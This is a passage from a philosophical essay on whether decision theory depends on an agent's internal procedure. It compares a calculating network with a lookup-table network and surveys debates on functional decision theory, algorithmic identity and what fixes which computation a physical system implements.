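Martin Davies developed Evans's idea into a set of conditions, which Budding (2025) applies to language models in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* The main condition is that a single mechanism inside the system should produce all the responses that belong together in meaning. Budding gives the example of a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". If one mechanism produces all its answers about the Eiffel Tower, changing that mechanism will change them all, whereas if the network has memorised each sentence separately, changing one answer will leave the others as they were. Budding replies to Quine that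 an experimenter can distinguish the two networks by intervening on their insides, even if their answers don't distinguish them.

Davies doubted that neural networks could meet his conditions. He thought that inputs with a shared meaning must also share some physical feature that sends them to the same mechanism, and a network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and in "a cup of coffee". Budding proposes a weaker condition, which requires only that a language model represent similar inputs close together, so that it processes them in similar ways. As evidence for this, Budding cites experiments in which researchers edited one fact in a model and found that its answers to reworded questions changed too. The weaker condition makes tacit knowledge a matter of degree, since representations can be more or less close and processing more or less similar.

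### The same test on Networks A and B

For A and B, the counterpart of a word's meaning could be the predictor's accuracy in Newcomb's problem. Suppose that A follows FDT and that both networks face four versions of the problem, with the same predictor but a different prize in the opaque box each time. If the predictor's accuracy is *p* and the prize is *M*, one-boxing is worth *p* × *M* and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × *M*, so A takes one box whenever *p* is greater than ½ + 500/*M*.

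| Prize | A one-boxes if accuracy is above | Choice at 99% | Choice at 80% | Choice at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 50.05% | One box | One box | One box |
| $10,000 | 55% | One box | One box | One box |
| $2,000 | 75% | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| $1,250 | 90% | One box | Both boxes | Both boxes |

To run the test, an experimenter has to leave the predictor's stated accuracy at 99% and change the network's internal representation of that accuracy. Changing the stated accuracy to 60% would create a new decision problem, and B has a stored choice for that problem which is, by assumption, the same as A's.

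In A, all four calculations draw on one internal state that represents the accuracy. If she sets that state to 60%, A switches to taking both boxes in the last two versions and keeps its choice in the first two, as the formula predicts. In B, she can overwrite the stored choice for the $2,000 version, but this has no effect on the $1,250 version. To give B all of A's new choices, she would have to work out and enter each one herself.

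The test has to suit the theory. If A followed CDT, it would take both boxes whatever the predictor's accuracy, so changing its estimate of that accuracy would reveal nothing. The experimenter would need to change something that affects a CDT follower's choice, such as what the network thinks each action would cause.

One version of B would also pass the test. B has to recognise a problem before it can retrieve a choice, and it might do this by registering the prize and the accuracy separately and using both to find the right entry, much as someone reads a mileage chart by row and column. If the experimenter changed the registered accuracy to 60%, B would return the choices stored for the 60% problems. Its choices would shift together in the same pattern as A's, even though B constructs no hypotheticals.

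If a network's choices shift together, this shows that they depend on a common state, but not what the network does with that state. To find out, the experimenter would have to intervene at a later stage. For instance, lowering the value A has assigned to one-boxing in the $2,000 version would make A take both boxes, but B has no such value to lower.

Evans's example has the same gap. A speaker could keep 100 separate meanings in a grid with a row for each name and a column for each predicate. If she lost a row, she would lose ten sentences together, just like the speaker with 21 axioms. But she would still have to learn 100 meanings to fill the grid, and if *F* turned out to mean bearded, she would have to correct ten of them. Patterns of loss, learning and revision together are much better evidence than any one of them alone.

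### A different procedure or only more behaviour

Quine asked for a difference in what speakers would observably do, and Evans described one. A behaviourist can reply that Evans found only more behaviour. Someone who understands ninety new sentences after hearing ten others behaves differently from someone who doesn't. The two speakers seemed equivalent only because we had considered what they do with sentences they already know, and had ignored how they learn new ones and how injuries affect what they understand.

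The behaviourist is right about lessons, because they are ordinary inputs and a large enough table can include them. Block's machine picks each reply by looking up the whole conversation so far. A bigger version of B could likewise store a choice for every possible series of lessons followed by every possible problem. After enough reports of the predictor's failures, it would start taking both boxes at the same point as a version of A that learns. No series of lessons could distinguish the two, so although patterns of learning are evidence about the procedure, they can mislead.

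A network's responses to internal changes are harder to count as more behaviour. A behaviourist can put the same question to every system, but she can set the state that represents the accuracy to 60% only in systems that have such a state. If she adds these changes to her list of inputs, she must describe the network's parts to write the list.

Block makes a similar point about a different objection. A critic might say that people, unlike his machine, could keep up a sensible conversation forever if they had unlimited memory and never got bored. Block agrees, but points out that to state this condition, the critic has to separate memory and motivation from the mechanisms that process language, and a behaviourist is not supposed to rely on such distinctions. In the same way, a behaviourist who accepts that A and B would respond differently to internal changes has accepted that their procedures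 differ, though she can still deny that the difference has anything to do with decision theory.

### Judging choices and producing them

MacAskill's distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure gives her a good reason to deny that the procedure makes the decision theory. If CDT, EDT and FDT are standards for judging acts, then B conforms perfectly to a theory even though it doesn't use that theory to choose. We might learn by looking inside B whether it will still meet the standard after being damaged or changed, but not whether it meets the standard now.

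In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill treats CDT and EDT as standards of this kind and suspects that FDT is not one. Yudkowsky and Soares often argue that agents who run FDT get more of what they want, which is a claim about procedures. If that is their main claim, FDT isn't really a rival to CDT and EDT. Which procedure is best also depends on what the world is like. For example, if people burned followers of FDT at the stake, it would be better to follow any other procedure.

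MacAskill adds that the best procedure for a human wouldn't look like any of the three theories, because no brain could do their calculations at every moment. MacAskill is glad not to run any of them, and nearly always relies on rules of thumb.

This is awkward for the procedural view, because if a person has CDT only when she carries out its calculation, hardly anyone has ever had it, including the philosophers who defend it. A looser requirement would be more plausible. Perhaps someone has CDT to the extent that changes in her beliefs about the effects of her actions change her choices in the direction CDT recommends. A shopper who follows rules of thumb, but drops a whole group of them when she learns that they no longer work, is more like A than B.

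MacAskill proposes judging acts and agents separately, each by its expected effects. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting may be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, for instance because other people can often tell who will cooperate. Someone who accepts this could approve of the same choices in A and B and still have reasons to prefer one network to the other, such as B's enormous store.

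Abram Demski replied to MacAskill that FDT was meant as an umbrella term and was vague partly by design. He thought updateless decision theory made the standard clearer, because it judges whole policies by their expected utility according to the agent's original beliefs. MacAskill had objected that this would require someone who originally expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to choose avocado even after tasting both and finding that she prefers hummus. Demski answered that, even by her original beliefs, planning to have whichever she turns out to prefer is better than planning to have avocado regardless. Like UDT1.1, this standard gives A and B the same score, even though Demski was defending a family of theories whose supporters often talk about algorithms.

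The procedural view is more convincing as an account of what it takes for a system to have a decision theory than as an account of the content of those theories. One reason is that it can explain mistakes. Suppose a fault causes A to take both boxes in one problem out of a million, although its calculation favours taking only one. If a decision theory is just a map from problems to choices, A now has a slightly different theory, and its odd choice follows that theory. It seems more natural to say that A follows FDT and made a mistake. If the same odd choice were in B's store, nothing else in B would conflict with it. We could call it a mistake only by comparing B with A, or with what B's designers intended.

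Someone who thinks of decision theories as maps could say that an agent's theory is whichever simple map best fits its choices. That would allow for slips, but the agent's choices alone would no longer determine its theory. She would have to explain why simplicity should settle which theory the agent has, when looking inside the agent might show that it uses a more complicated rule.

Another reason is that a decision theory is a rule for choosing based on beliefs and goals, and B may not have any. Evans thought it essential to a belief that it be "at the service of many distinct projects". In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Susie's belief that a pot of soup contains cyanide might lead her to refuse the soup, warn her friends or serve it to her enemies. A's estimate of the predictor's accuracy could be like this if A also used it to bet on what is in the opaque box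 or to advise someone else. B's stored instruction to take one box is useful in only one problem. If B has no beliefs, the procedural view gives us more reason to say that B has no decision theory than to say that it has a different one from A.

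## Whether functional decision theory identifies agents by function or by algorithm

People often say that functional decision theory (FDT) identifies an agent with the algorithm she runs. If they are right, FDT fits well with the procedural view, because Networks A and B run different algorithms and A has no special reason to link B's choices to its own. The theory's name suggests that it identifies agents by function instead, which would give A such a reason, since A and B compute the same function. The theory's proponents use both "algorithm" and "function", sometimes in neighbouring sentences.

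### The wording of the main texts

Yudkowsky and Soares mostly write about functions. They describe an agent's decision process as implementing "a fixed mathematical decision function", and their two calculators "may differ in design". They also imagine calculators on opposite sides of the universe, built by humans and aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. They don't ask how the calculators add in either case. This favours the function reading but isn't conclusive, because machines of different design can use the same method, just as one program can run on two makes of computer.

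Other phrases suggest that the theory identifies agents by algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the decision function as "a collection of rules and methods" for getting from beliefs and goals to an action, which sounds like more than a pairing of inputs with outputs. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, their agent notes that she and her twin follow the same course of reasoning, and asks how "this very course of reasoning" should conclude. That description would not fit networks A and B, because B looks up its answer. But the story stipulates that the twins reason alike, while the definition of subjunctive dependence requires only that they compute the same function.

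Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, prefer the word "algorithm". They think of agents as instantiations of a decision algorithm "combined with credences and utilities", where credences are degrees of belief. Their slogan for FDT is "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." But in the sentence before the slogan, they write that the agent intervenes on the function that determines her act. They also explain that the twins agree because instances of one function can't give different outputs for the same input. The 2017 abstract ends by acknowledging that FDT needs a theory of "algorithmic similarity". The abstract of the version published in a philosophy journal under the same title (Levinstein and Soares 2020) omits that sentence but keeps the one about "multiple implementations of the same mathematical function".

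One of their examples is more informative than the slogan. An agent aims a gun at a despot. Killing him is worth 10 to her, missing is worth −30 because he will take revenge on the country, and not shooting is worth 0. A brain lesion that steadies the nerves but makes the hands shake affects 20% of people. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit.

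Soares and Levinstein don't draw an arrow from the lesion to the output of FDT, because FDT is a deterministic function, and no lesion can change a function's output for a given input. The lesion can, however, change which algorithm the agent's brain runs. Their graph therefore has a separate node called "Algorithm", with arrows leading into it from both the lesion and the output of FDT.

In the worked version of the case, some brains shoot or abstain automatically, while the others do whatever FDT recommends. FDT's output affects only this second group, and one in five of them has the lesion, the same rate as in the whole population. Shooting is then worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so FDT recommends it. The agent in this graph intervenes on the output of a function, not on the algorithm in her head as the slogan suggests, and that algorithm may or may not compute the function.

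### Computations in timeless decision theory

FDT replaced an earlier theory, which GreaterWrong's *Timeless Decision Theory* summarises as deciding as if one determined the output of the abstract computation one implements. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) distinguishes a computation from an algorithm. An algorithm is a template, such as "multiply by X". If we set X to 987 and supply the input 678, we get a computation, 678 × 987, which has only one output.

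Yudkowsky imagines two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both about to compute 678 × 987. A gambler has inspected both machines thoroughly. She knows that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168 and thinks them equally likely. She would pay $1 for a bet that wins $10 if the Mongolian calculator shows 669,186, or for one that wins $10 if the Neptunian calculator shows 669,168. But she wouldn't pay even ten cents for a bet that wins $100 if both happen. If the displays were independent, that bet would be worth $25. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the unknown answer to the gambler's model of the world, with an arrow to each display.

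In timeless decision theory, an agent represents her own decision by a node for the output of a computation. Other systems share the node if their computation counts as the same one, and Yudkowsky does not require the two to have the same steps. When the young Gauss's teacher told him to add up the numbers from 1 to 100, he used a shortcut that gave the same answer, 5050, as the long addition his teacher had in mind. A predictor might likewise have a shortcut that provably returns the same choice as the agent's own deliberation, and Yudkowsky allows the agent to treat the two computations as a single node.

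This counts strongly against the algorithm reading, at least for the earlier theory. But the agreement must be provable. Yudkowsky merges the nodes because he thinks an agent should not base a decision on a world she can see is contradictory. If two computations always agree but she has no way of knowing it, she can imagine them disagreeing without seeing any contradiction. So A would share a node with B if A could prove that they always choose alike, but not merely because they do.

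### Equation (4)

The formula for FDT in the 2017 paper, its equation (4), is more precise than the prose around it. With angle brackets to mark a variable in the agent's model of the world, it reads:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(⟨FDT(P, G, x)⟩ = *a*))

- **P**, her beliefs, takes the form of probabilities. They cover the value of the outcome, V, so her goals enter the formula through P.
- **G**, her map of dependencies, is a graph that includes logical and mathematical dependence as well as causal dependence.
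- **x** is what she has observed.
- **⟨FDT(P, G, x)⟩** is a variable that stands for the output of FDT when it receives exactly these inputs.
- **do(… = *a*)** sets that variable to the action *a*, recalculates everything that G places downstream of it, and leaves the rest alone.
- **argmaxₐ** picks the action for which the expected value, E(V | …), is highest.

FDT(P, G, x) appears on both sides of the equation. On the left it is the action the agent chooses, while on the right it is a variable in her model of the world whose value she doesn't know yet. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to a variable for 6288 + 1048, which she should believe with high probability equals 7336. Her model has to contain a name for a calculation that uses the model itself, but they point out that this is harmless because the logician Stephen Kleene proved that such self-reference is possible.

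Yudkowsky and Soares use types and tokens to contrast FDT with CDT. The word "see", for example, contains two tokens of the letter type *e*. A follower of CDT intervenes on a single token, her own physical act, whereas a follower of FDT intervenes on the type, so every token changes in her hypothetical, including her twin's act.

Because the formula includes x, even a single agent has more than one such variable. In the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills box B if and only if she expects the agent to take one box on seeing it full. An agent who sees a full box intervenes on ⟨FDT(P, G, full)⟩. A different variable, ⟨FDT(P, G, empty)⟩, represents what the agent would do on seeing an empty box. Let *q* be the agent's probability that she would take both boxes in that case.

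| Output on seeing a full box | If the predictor is right (99%) | If she is wrong (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 × *q* | $990,000 + $10 × *q* |
| Both boxes | $1,000 × *q* | $1,001,000 | $10,010 + $990 × *q* |

One-boxing does much better whatever *q* is. The agent uses the same *q* in both rows, so she varies FDT's output for one input while holding its output for another input fixed.

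This bears on a question raised by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a journal and later published his objections as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He asks whether we may assume, when we suppose that FDT gave a different output in one problem, that its outputs in other problems stay the same. If we can't assume this, Schwarz warns, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. Yudkowsky and Soares keep the other output fixed in this calculation, but they give no general rule for when an agent may do so.

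### Followers of one theory with different variables

The clearest case in which sharing FDT does not produce dependence is their treatment of the smoking lesion, a problem they regard as contrived. Because the lesion causes a love of smoking, they give the agent two possible sets of goals. She values smoking at $1,000 if she has the lesion and at −$1 if she doesn't, and she can't tell which goals she has. Goals are part of P, so there are two variables, one for FDT's output given each set of goals.

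Suppose she has the lesion, thinks there is a 50% chance that she does, and is sure that she would refrain without it. When she considers smoking, she sets only the variable for an agent who loves smoking. The other variable stays at "refrain", and her chance of having the lesion stays at 50%. The expected value of smoking is ½ × $11,000 + ½ × $990,000 = $500,500, and that of refraining is $500,000, so she smokes. Both versions of her follow FDT perfectly, but she treats the other version's choice as independent of her own.

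The phrase "her decision function" can therefore refer to three different things, which correspond to Yudkowsky's examples from arithmetic:

| Arithmetic | Decision theory | Who shares it |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply | FDT | Everyone who follows the theory |
| Multiply by 987 | FDT with P and G filled in | Followers with the same beliefs, goals and graph |
| 678 × 987 | FDT with P, G and x filled in | Followers who have also observed the same things |

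Two agents have the same decision theory if they both use FDT, even if its arguments differ between them. Equation (4) is about FDT with all its arguments specified. When Soares and Levinstein describe an agent as an algorithm combined with credences and utilities, they mean something close to FDT with P and G specified. "Algorithm" in their description refers to the theory, which can't identify an agent by itself because all followers of FDT would then be the same agent.

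Schwarz seems to have the unfilled version in mind. On his reading, a follower of FDT asks what would happen if the theory recommended a different act and every follower in history who faced the problem therefore acted differently. He imagines someone deciding whether to have children. She knows that having them would make her miserable, but she is glad to exist and believes that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, she would probably never have been born, so Schwarz concludes that it recommends having them.

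By equation (4), this follows only if her father's choice depends on her variable, which is filled in with her own beliefs, goals and observations. If he wanted different things, his choice came from another variable, and her graph would need a link between the two. If his situation was just like hers, Schwarz's conclusion is harder to avoid. Yudkowsky discusses two people, Mary and Norman, who each work out what would be best for themselves. Their calculations differ only in the name, so once we replace "Mary" and "Norman" with "I", they are in a sense the same computation.

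Yudkowsky and Soares use a loose standard for what counts as the same input. In one of their examples, ten people can each pay $1,000 to vote, and each receives $1,000,000 if all ten do. They argue that followers of FDT will vote because each knows that the others reason symmetrically. But ten real people would have different memories and slightly different beliefs, so equation (4), read strictly, gives them ten variables. The argument works only if the graph connects those variables or if we can ignore differences that don't affect the decision. Yudkowsky had suggested something like the second option in 2010. A predictor could simulate an agent in a blue room to find out what she will do in a green one, since the colour of the walls is unlikely to affect her reasoning about the boxes.

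### "Algorithmic decision theory"

In a 2017 post, DragonGod argued that FDT should be called algorithmic decision theory because it relies on sameness of algorithm. A functional theory, in DragonGod's view, would treat different decision algorithms as equivalent when they compute the same function, as bubble sort and merge sort do. DragonGod described causal dependence as a special case of algorithmic dependence, and algorithmic dependence as a special case of functional dependence, and concluded that a functional theory should solve every problem that an algorithmic one solves, and more.

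Stuart Armstrong replied to the post and advised DragonGod to ask Soares. He guessed that Soares would agree that a decision theory should recognise equivalent algorithms, and that any failure to do so came from not yet being able to specify the equivalence fully. He also wondered whether an agent unsure about another system could treat this as uncertainty about which input-output map the system has.

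Another commenter, Manfred, was less sure that input-output maps were enough. If a predictor is a black box, all that matters is how well its predictions match the agent's choices. But the agent has to learn how well they match, and Manfred thought the agent would do this by considering which computations the predictor might be running. We do the same with calculators. We expect a new calculator to get a sum right even if nobody has tried it before, because we think the calculator adds, not because we have compared all its answers with another calculator's.

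Armstrong and Manfred can both be right. One choice could depend on another because both come from the same function, while knowledge of the algorithm is the usual evidence that the function is the same. This would explain why proponents of FDT so often mention copies and shared reasoning even though their definition requires neither. DragonGod's complaint is fair against the slogan about intervening on the algorithm, but it does not fit the definition of subjunctive dependence or Yudkowsky's remarks about Gauss.

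### Choosing a decision rule

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) offers a reading that separates what the agent chooses from what connects her to others. A mechanised causal graph has two variables for each thing it describes, one for the thing itself and one for the mechanism that sets it. The mechanism behind a decision D is the agent's decision rule, written D̃, which specifies what she does for each observation she might make. In Newcomb's problem, D̃ has an arrow to her decision and another to the mechanism behind the prediction.

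A follower of CDT calculates the expected utility E(U | do(D = *d*)), given her observations. A follower of FDT calculates E(U | do(D̃ = *d̃*)) without conditioning on her observations. MacDermott and colleagues describe FDT as CDT with two changes: the agent chooses a decision rule instead of an act, and she uses a logical notion of causation instead of a physical one. Equation (4) is slightly different, because there the agent selects the rule's output for one observation. But Yudkowsky and Soares say they also prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy.

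The second change matters when an agent meets a twin with identical source code, which a compiler has turned into a policy on each machine. A physical intervention would change only the compiled policy on the agent's machine. In a logical intervention, the agent supposes that the source code compiles differently wherever it runs, so the twin's policy changes too. An agent who chooses a decision rule but considers only physical causation takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because the prediction depends on her rule. But she still defects against her twin, whereas a follower of FDT cooperates.

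This agent chooses a function, since a decision rule maps observations to decisions. But her connection to the twin comes from identical source code, which is about the strictest possible standard of algorithmic sameness. The example doesn't cover a twin whose source code differs but compiles into the same policy. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an agent would find out what a logical intervention changes.

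### Between a function and an algorithm

A purely mathematical reading of "function" also has a problem. If a function is only a pairing of inputs with outputs, changing one output makes it a different function. Asking "What if my decision function had a different output?" would then be the same as asking "What if I had a different decision function?"

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between asking what would happen if the agent's decision function had a different output and asking what would happen if she used a different function. They consider a variant of FDT in which the agent asks the second question, going through a list of other functions and imitating whichever would serve her best. They reject it because she would still have to imagine that everyone who predicts her actual function behaves as if it were another. FDT instead compares the possible outputs of "this very function",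 which makes sense only if it can remain the same function, at least in the agent's imagination, when its output changes. Something other than its list of outputs must therefore identify it.

Functional decision theory could identify agents by a definition of the function they compute, which is less specific than an algorithm. "The sum of two numbers" defines a function without explaining how to add. Equation (4) defines which act to choose, but doesn't fix the order in which to evaluate the acts or how to store the results. The texts fit best with this intermediate reading, on which a choice depends on a function as defined in a particular way, and any system that computes the function under that definition shares the dependence, whatever steps it takes. A network that evaluated the acts in a different order from A would clearly share it.

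B is a harder case, because the natural definition of its output is "whatever the store contains for this problem". This differs from A's definition, even though the two always pick out the same action. Similarly, 6288 + 1048 and 2 × 3668 both equal 7336. If someone imagines that the sum had come to 7000, Equation (4) doesn't determine whether the product changes too until she decides whether her graph contains an arrow from one to the other. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they don't know how to construct such graphs, and call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. They also remain agnostic about what computations are, while some critics doubt that there is any fact about which one a physical system carries out.

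Drawing an arrow wherever outputs agree would not solve the problem. Followers of CDT, EDT and FDT will all take a $100 bill over a $1 bill, but it would be strange to conclude that CDT would have recommended the $1 bill if FDT had. A and B agree on every problem, not just an easy one, but none of these texts establishes whether that justifies an arrow from A's decision function to B's choice.

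## The view that no fact settles which algorithm a system runs

Some philosophers would say that whether two systems run the same algorithm depends on how we choose to describe them, so no fact settles whether A and B do. A follower of FDT would then have no basis for deciding which arrows belong in her map of dependencies.

### Two calculators and a minus sign

MacAskill argues for this view in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* with a pair of calculators. One is ordinary, and the other, from a foreign country, is identical except that it shows a minus sign where we would expect none and omits it where we would expect one. For 6288 + 1048, the ordinary calculator shows 7336 and the foreign one shows −7336. For 5 − 9, they show −4 and 4.

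If a minus sign on the foreign display means what it means to us, the foreign calculator works out the answer and then shows its negative, so the two machines run different algorithms. But in that country, a minus sign might mark a positive number and its absence a negative one. In that case, both machines always show the right answer, and they run one algorithm with two notations. The foreign machine's circuits are the same under either interpretation. MacAskill concludes that there are two physical processes here and no deeper fact about whether they "really" run the same algorithm.

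This matters for FDT because its followers treat some correlations as dependence and ignore the rest. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem simulates the agent on a computer. If we read the computer's output in one way, it ran the agent's algorithm, and she should take one box. If we read it in another way, it ran a different algorithm that happens to correlate with hers, and she should take both. MacAskill thinks the choice between the readings is arbitrary, so FDT gives no determinate advice even when the predictor simulates the agent. (Predictors who never run anything like the agent's algorithm raise a separate problem.)

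According to MacAskill, the best reply would be a convincing account of when two physical processes run the same algorithm. But most accounts match physical states with computational states, and there are usually many ways to do this, so a single process runs many algorithms at once. Some part of the US economy might match the agent's algorithm. If she imagined her algorithm giving a different output, she would then have to imagine a different economy too. That could change the value of the outcome far more than the money in the boxes, although the economy clearly has nothing to do with her choice.

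An agent who looks for other systems that run her algorithm could therefore find none or far too many.

### One gate with two functions

MacAskill writes about algorithms, but on the first reading the two calculators also compute different functions, since one gives the answer and the other its negative. Relabelling is therefore also a problem for anyone who thinks that identical choices make an identical decision theory.

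Fresco (2021) gives a simpler example in *Long-arm functional individuation of computation*. An electrical gate takes two input voltages and produces one output voltage. Each voltage is either low (1 to 3 volts) or high (4 to 6 volts), and the output is high only if both inputs are.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
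| Low, high | Low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| High, low | Low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| High, high | High | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

With the first labelling the gate computes AND, because it returns 1 only when both inputs are 1. With the second it computes OR, because it returns 1 when at least one input is 1. The voltages give no reason to prefer either labelling.

When we assumed that Networks A and B return the same choice in every problem, we also assumed that we know which output of each network means "one box". If both networks print a 0 or a 1, an observer could swap the meanings of B's outputs and conclude that B disagrees with A about Newcomb's problem. But it is easy to settle what the outputs mean if each network controls a robot's hand, because the hand takes one box or two and the robot gets the money accordingly.

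It is much harder to say what fixes the meaning of a state halfway through A's computation, because that state doesn't produce an action by itself. We could therefore agree on which function A computes and still disagree about which algorithm it runs. Relabelling casts doubt on whether two networks compute the same function, but it casts more doubt on whether they run the same algorithm.

### What could fix the labels

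Philosophers of computation have proposed several ways to decide what a system computes. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024), in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, separate two problems such a proposal might have to solve. One is how to label the states, as with the AND/OR gate. The other is which physical states to group as a single state.

They illustrate the grouping problem with a circuit that moves a robotic arm. Its voltages can be low (1 to 2 volts), medium (3 to 4) or high (5 to 6). Two low inputs give a low output, two high inputs give a high output, and every other pair gives a medium output. If we group medium with high, the circuit computes OR. If we group medium with low, it computes AND. The lower group means 0 and the higher group means 1 both times, so we have changed the function without swapping any labels. We can also keep all three levels apart,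 which gives a three-valued function.

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini thinks only grouping is a real problem. He writes that relabelling "does not alter how the system works or what it's capable of". If he is right, MacAskill's calculators differ only in notation. Even then, the economy could still be a problem, because finding an algorithm in it would involve grouping its states in some convenient way.

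On semantic accounts, what a system computes depends partly on what its states represent. How people in the foreign country use the minus sign would then settle whether the two calculators run the same algorithm. It would be odd for FDT to rely on this. Two predictors could own physically identical computers that fill the boxes in the same way, and the agent might still have to one-box with one and two-box with the other because their engineers had attached different meanings to a symbol.

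Mechanistic accounts of computation leave meaning out. Fresco discusses a version by Joe Dewhurst, who identifies a computation by physical properties alone. For Dewhurst, the table of voltages completely describes what the gate computes, so the question of whether it computes AND or OR does not arise. On this account, hardly any two machines compute the same thing. Even two gates of the same make in one phone will have slightly different voltage ranges, so they perform different computations. A follower of FDT who accepted this account would have no reason to think that a computer could run the algorithm in her brain, however good the simulation.

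Dimitri Coelho Mollo's version is less strict. He counts voltages as the same if the device responds to them in the same way, and compares devices by their overall pattern of responses. A gate that works with water pressure can then perform the same computation as an electrical one. Logical labels such as AND are applied only afterwards, when someone interprets the computation. On this account, the two calculators probably perform the same computation, because each display on one corresponds to exactly one display on the other. Fresco objects that we may have to decide which function a device computes before we can tell which voltages to group together. Fresco also thinks this account separates computation from the explanations scientists want. For example, researchers found that a neuron in the locust multiplies to trigger an escape from approaching objects at the right moment, and this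 explanation uses a mathematical label, "multiplies".

Fresco and colleagues favour a functional account, on which a system's computation can depend on what the system is for. Piccinini also allows a system's surroundings to matter, but in an animal he looks no further than its sensory receptors and muscle fibres. Fresco and colleagues reply that this doesn't settle what the circuit computes, because the arm moves in the same way whether we describe the circuit as computing AND or OR, so we have to ask what the movements are for.

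Their account works well for Newcomb's problem. The predictor runs a simulation to predict the agent's choice and uses its output to decide whether to fill box B. An output means "one box" if it leads the predictor to fill the box. No part of the US economy has the function of predicting the agent's choice, so a chance resemblance between the economy's states and the agent's would not make the economy a copy of the agent's algorithm.

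### Whether a rock implements every automaton

The economy example is a mild form of a much older worry. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton. A finite-state automaton is a machine defined by a list of states and a rule for which state comes next. If Putnam was right, both B and a rock run whatever algorithm A runs.

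Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument and replies to it. The argument compares an automaton that alternates between two states, X and Y, with a rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, partly because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. We can call the range of states it passes through in the first minute *s*₁, in the second *s*₂, and so on up to *s*₇. If we define *x* as "*s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇" and *y* as "*s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆", the rock goes through *x*, *y*, *x*, *y*, *x*, *y*, *x*, just as the automaton goes through X, Y, X, Y, X, Y, X. We can do the same for any automaton that takes no input.

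Chalmers replies that this only matches the steps the automaton takes on one run. To implement the automaton, a system must be built so that it would go to *y* if it were in *x*, however it got there. If someone had kicked the rock at 12:03, it might have ended up in a state in neither group. The system must also be able to make the transitions that don't occur on the run, but nothing in the rock corresponds to what the automaton would have done from another starting state.

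These requirements are easier to meet than they seem. Chalmers shows that a system can meet them for every automaton without inputs if it contains a clock, which goes reliably through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. He concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind.

For automata with inputs and outputs, Putnam accepted that we can't map the inputs and outputs however we like, so he claimed only that any system with the right pattern of inputs and outputs implements the automaton. Chalmers again finds a gap in the proof, but also finds that a small addition nearly closes it. If a system has a dial and keeps a record of every input, it implements every finite-state automaton with the same pattern of inputs and outputs.

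This has the strange consequence that a machine that always outputs 0 can implement the automaton of a machine that does a long calculation to find out whether its input is prime, then outputs 0 either way. The first machine needs only a dial and a record of its inputs. By the same reasoning, Network B would implement A's automaton if we added a dial and a record of every problem it had faced. B would then have A's algorithm, even though the added parts had no effect on its choices.

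Chalmers responds by using a combinatorial-state automaton instead, in which each state is a list of components and the rule specifies how each component changes depending on the others. Every component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the system must follow the rule for every combination of the components' values. In such a description of A, one component could hold the value of one-boxing and another the value of two-boxing. B would need two regions with the same functions, and a list of past problems does not provide them.

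False implementations are still possible in principle, but they grow very fast. Each component would have to store the whole previous state of the system, so a system with three components would triple in size at every step. After 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers would like to exclude these implementations too. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but leaves the details open. He also worries that his condition about separate regions is too strict, since ordinary computers move data around in memory.

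The philosopher Mark Bishop rejected the appeal to what a system would have done. His *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002) defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited time every open system implements the series of states an automaton goes through on one run. This may be a problem for theories of consciousness, if someone's experience now depends only on what her brain is actually doing. It is much less of a problem for FDT, because a follower of FDT asks what would be different if her decision function had a different output. If a rock matches only her actual steps, that gives her no reason to think the rock would be different.

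Chalmers accepts a weak form of the view that computation depends on the observer. Every system implements many automata, including a trivial one with a single state, and which of them we mention depends on our purposes. Shagrir adds that one system can implement several complex automata at the same time. Chalmers agrees that this can happen, for example when a computer runs two programs, but denies that it makes any of the descriptions less objective.

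If Chalmers is right, there are facts about which automata A and B implement, and A and B have some of these automata in common but not others. Whether they run "the same algorithm" then depends on the level of description chosen. This is a much weaker claim than that a rock implements every computation, but it doesn't settle which of the shared automata gives A a reason, under FDT, to link B's choice to its own.

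### Replies in defence of FDT

Abram Demski replied to MacAskill in the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He agreed that indeterminacy is a big challenge for FDT, but thought MacAskill also needed facts about algorithms.

Many people think minds depend on computation. Demski expects that whether an organism is suffering depends on which computations occur in it, and that physical facts matter only because they determine those computations. Someone who denies that there are facts about computation needs a different theory of mind.

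Demski also needs such facts for anthropic reasoning, or reasoning about which observer one might be. An agent in Newcomb's problem may wonder whether she is the real person or the predictor's simulation, and Neal's exception to two-boxing depends on this possibility. She can take it seriously only if a computer could run the same thoughts as a person.

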